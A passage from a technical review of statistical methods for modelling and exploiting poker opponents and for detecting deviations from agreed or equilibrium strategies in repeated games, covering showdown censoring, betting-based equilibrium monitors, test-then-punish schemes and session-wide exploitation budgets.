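The audit limits the method to games that a computer can search completely. Leduc has 288 distinct decision situations and the five-rank version has 780, far fewer than Texas hold'em. In a large game, the program would have to estimate the worst case, and a search that missed the opponent's best reply would underestimate the loss. Li and Huang name a reliable approximate audit as a central goal for future work. They designed the method, set up the competing methods and ran all the tests, so the results still need independent confirmation.

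### What folded hands hide

A confidence sequence is valid only for the quantity it measures, which in poker may not be the one the modeler needs. Suppose an opponent facing a last-round bet folds half its strong hands and half its weak ones. The modeler sees the opponent's cards only after a call, so if it estimates the folding rate for each kind of hand from the cards it has seen, it gets zero for both. More data narrow the interval around zero until it excludes the true rate of one half. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* proves that this kind of failure occurs whenever some actions are more likely than others to lead to a showdown.

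The modeler can recover the hidden folds by subtraction. If the opponent holds a strong hand in 50 percent of deals, and calls and shows one in 30 percent, it must have folded a strong hand in the other 20 percent. This works only if every hand the opponent doesn't fold reaches a showdown, so the modeler sometimes has to steer play there. These probing strategies stay within the loss limit described earlier.

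With a million hands of data, such probing raised the program's guaranteed gain against one over-folding opponent from 0.485 to 0.692. The estimates assume that the opponent keeps the same strategy while the program collects data, but a deceiver may change strategy during that time.

CS-RNR handles hidden cards more simply, by dividing each observation among the hands the opponent might have held. It relies on its 10-point margin to allow for the resulting error.

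### Betting against equilibrium

Other researchers use similar statistics to monitor play without computing a response. Gauthier and colleagues test whether the players in a repeated game are in equilibrium at all. They imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that a particular player would have done better with a particular action. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth changes each round by the factor

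1 − λ*X*, where *X* = (payoff the player received) − (payoff the other action would have earned)

and λ is the share of wealth staked. In equilibrium, no alternative action does better on average, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. The chance that its wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. The monitor runs one such bet for every action of every player and raises the threshold to allow for the number of bets.

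In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one player mixes evenly and the other plays the half-rock mix from the first section. The gambler bets that the first player should have played paper. If it stakes 35 percent of its wealth, that wealth is multiplied by 1.35 when paper would have turned a loss into a win, and by 0.65 when paper would have turned a win into a loss. With six bets and a 5 percent false-alarm limit, the threshold is 120, and the gambler's wealth reaches it in about 210 rounds. A monitor that doesn't know the best stake can average over many stakes, but it takes somewhat longer to reach the threshold.

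Detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the deviation's size, so halving the deviation makes detection take about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulated soccer game, where the attacker sometimes made timid moves, and in a predator-prey game. In both games, the monitor compared the players with a specified strategy, because checking for equilibrium would have required knowing how the game would have gone after every alternative move.

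Such an alarm shows that play is out of equilibrium but not why. The analysis of detection times also assumes that a deviating player keeps to one strategy.

### How a good record protects a later deviation

The receiver in the ultimatum game answered an alarm by rejecting every later offer. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study a similar threat among players who agree to cooperate by following certain mixed strategies but see only one another's actions. Each player tests whether the others are keeping the agreement. When a test fails, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium that is no better for them than cooperation. If the players care enough about future payoffs, this threat makes large deviations unprofitable.

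The first test runs continuously and keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. After each action, it multiplies the score by the fraction of the time the player has chosen that action so far, slightly smoothed, and divides by the agreed probability. With two players and a 5 percent limit on false punishment, the test raises an alarm when the score reaches 40.

The limit on false punishment holds over an endless game, but Capitaine and colleagues can guarantee detection only if the deviator uses the same strategy throughout. Suppose a player has agreed to choose heads or tails with equal probability but switches to always playing heads:

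| Honest rounds before the switch | Rounds of heads before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 100, evenly split | 41 |
| 1,000, evenly split | 126 |

Honest play thus serves as a teaching phase, as it did for the poker bettor who was honest for 100 hands. For the same reason, CS-RNR was slow to detect the mistakes of the opponent that first played 400 equilibrium hands.

The second test divides the game into batches and checks each one separately, so a good record gives no protection after the current batch ends. The threat of punishment then deters all kinds of deviation, including those that change over time. But the risk of punishing honest players grows with each batch. If honest players fail 1 percent of batches by chance, they have a 63 percent chance of triggering permanent punishment within 100 batches.

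### One budget for the whole session

CS-RNR renews its allowance every hand, whereas *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) gives the program one budget for an entire session. The program starts with a fixed, near-equilibrium strategy. Whenever it departs from that strategy, it subtracts the size of the departure, measured by KL divergence, from the budget. Once the budget is gone, it plays the starting strategy for the rest of the session.

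The program therefore has to decide whether to exploit the opponent now or save its budget for later. Hu and colleagues tested this with sessions in which small opportunities came early and larger ones came late. The program still had enough budget for 78 percent of the valuable decisions, compared with 63 percent for a version that did not account for later opportunities. A deceiver could presumably take advantage of this by offering attractive decoys early, so that the program had little budget left for the deceiver's real mistakes.

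Hu and colleagues also tested a bait-and-switch opponent in Leduc. After the switch, their program needed about 12 hands before it consistently earned more than its starting strategy again. Ge and colleagues' search method needed about 23, and a program that counted actions needed about 42. The opponent switched at a hand fixed in advance, so it did not time the change to exploit what the program had learned.

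The session budget gives a weaker guarantee than CS-RNR's audit. If *B* is the budget and *U* the largest possible return, the program's expected return differs from that of its starting strategy by at most *U*√(2*B*). A budget of 0.01 therefore allows a drop of up to 14 percent of *U*. The program's measured exploitability in Leduc rose much less, from 0.016 for the starting strategy to 0.026.

This approach does not need a complete search of the game before each response, so Hu and colleagues could also test it in a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em. For that game, they report how much an opponent making a limited search for weaknesses won, rather than exact exploitability. This opponent won 34 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the adaptive program and 43 thousandths from the starting strategy. A more thorough opponent might win more from either.
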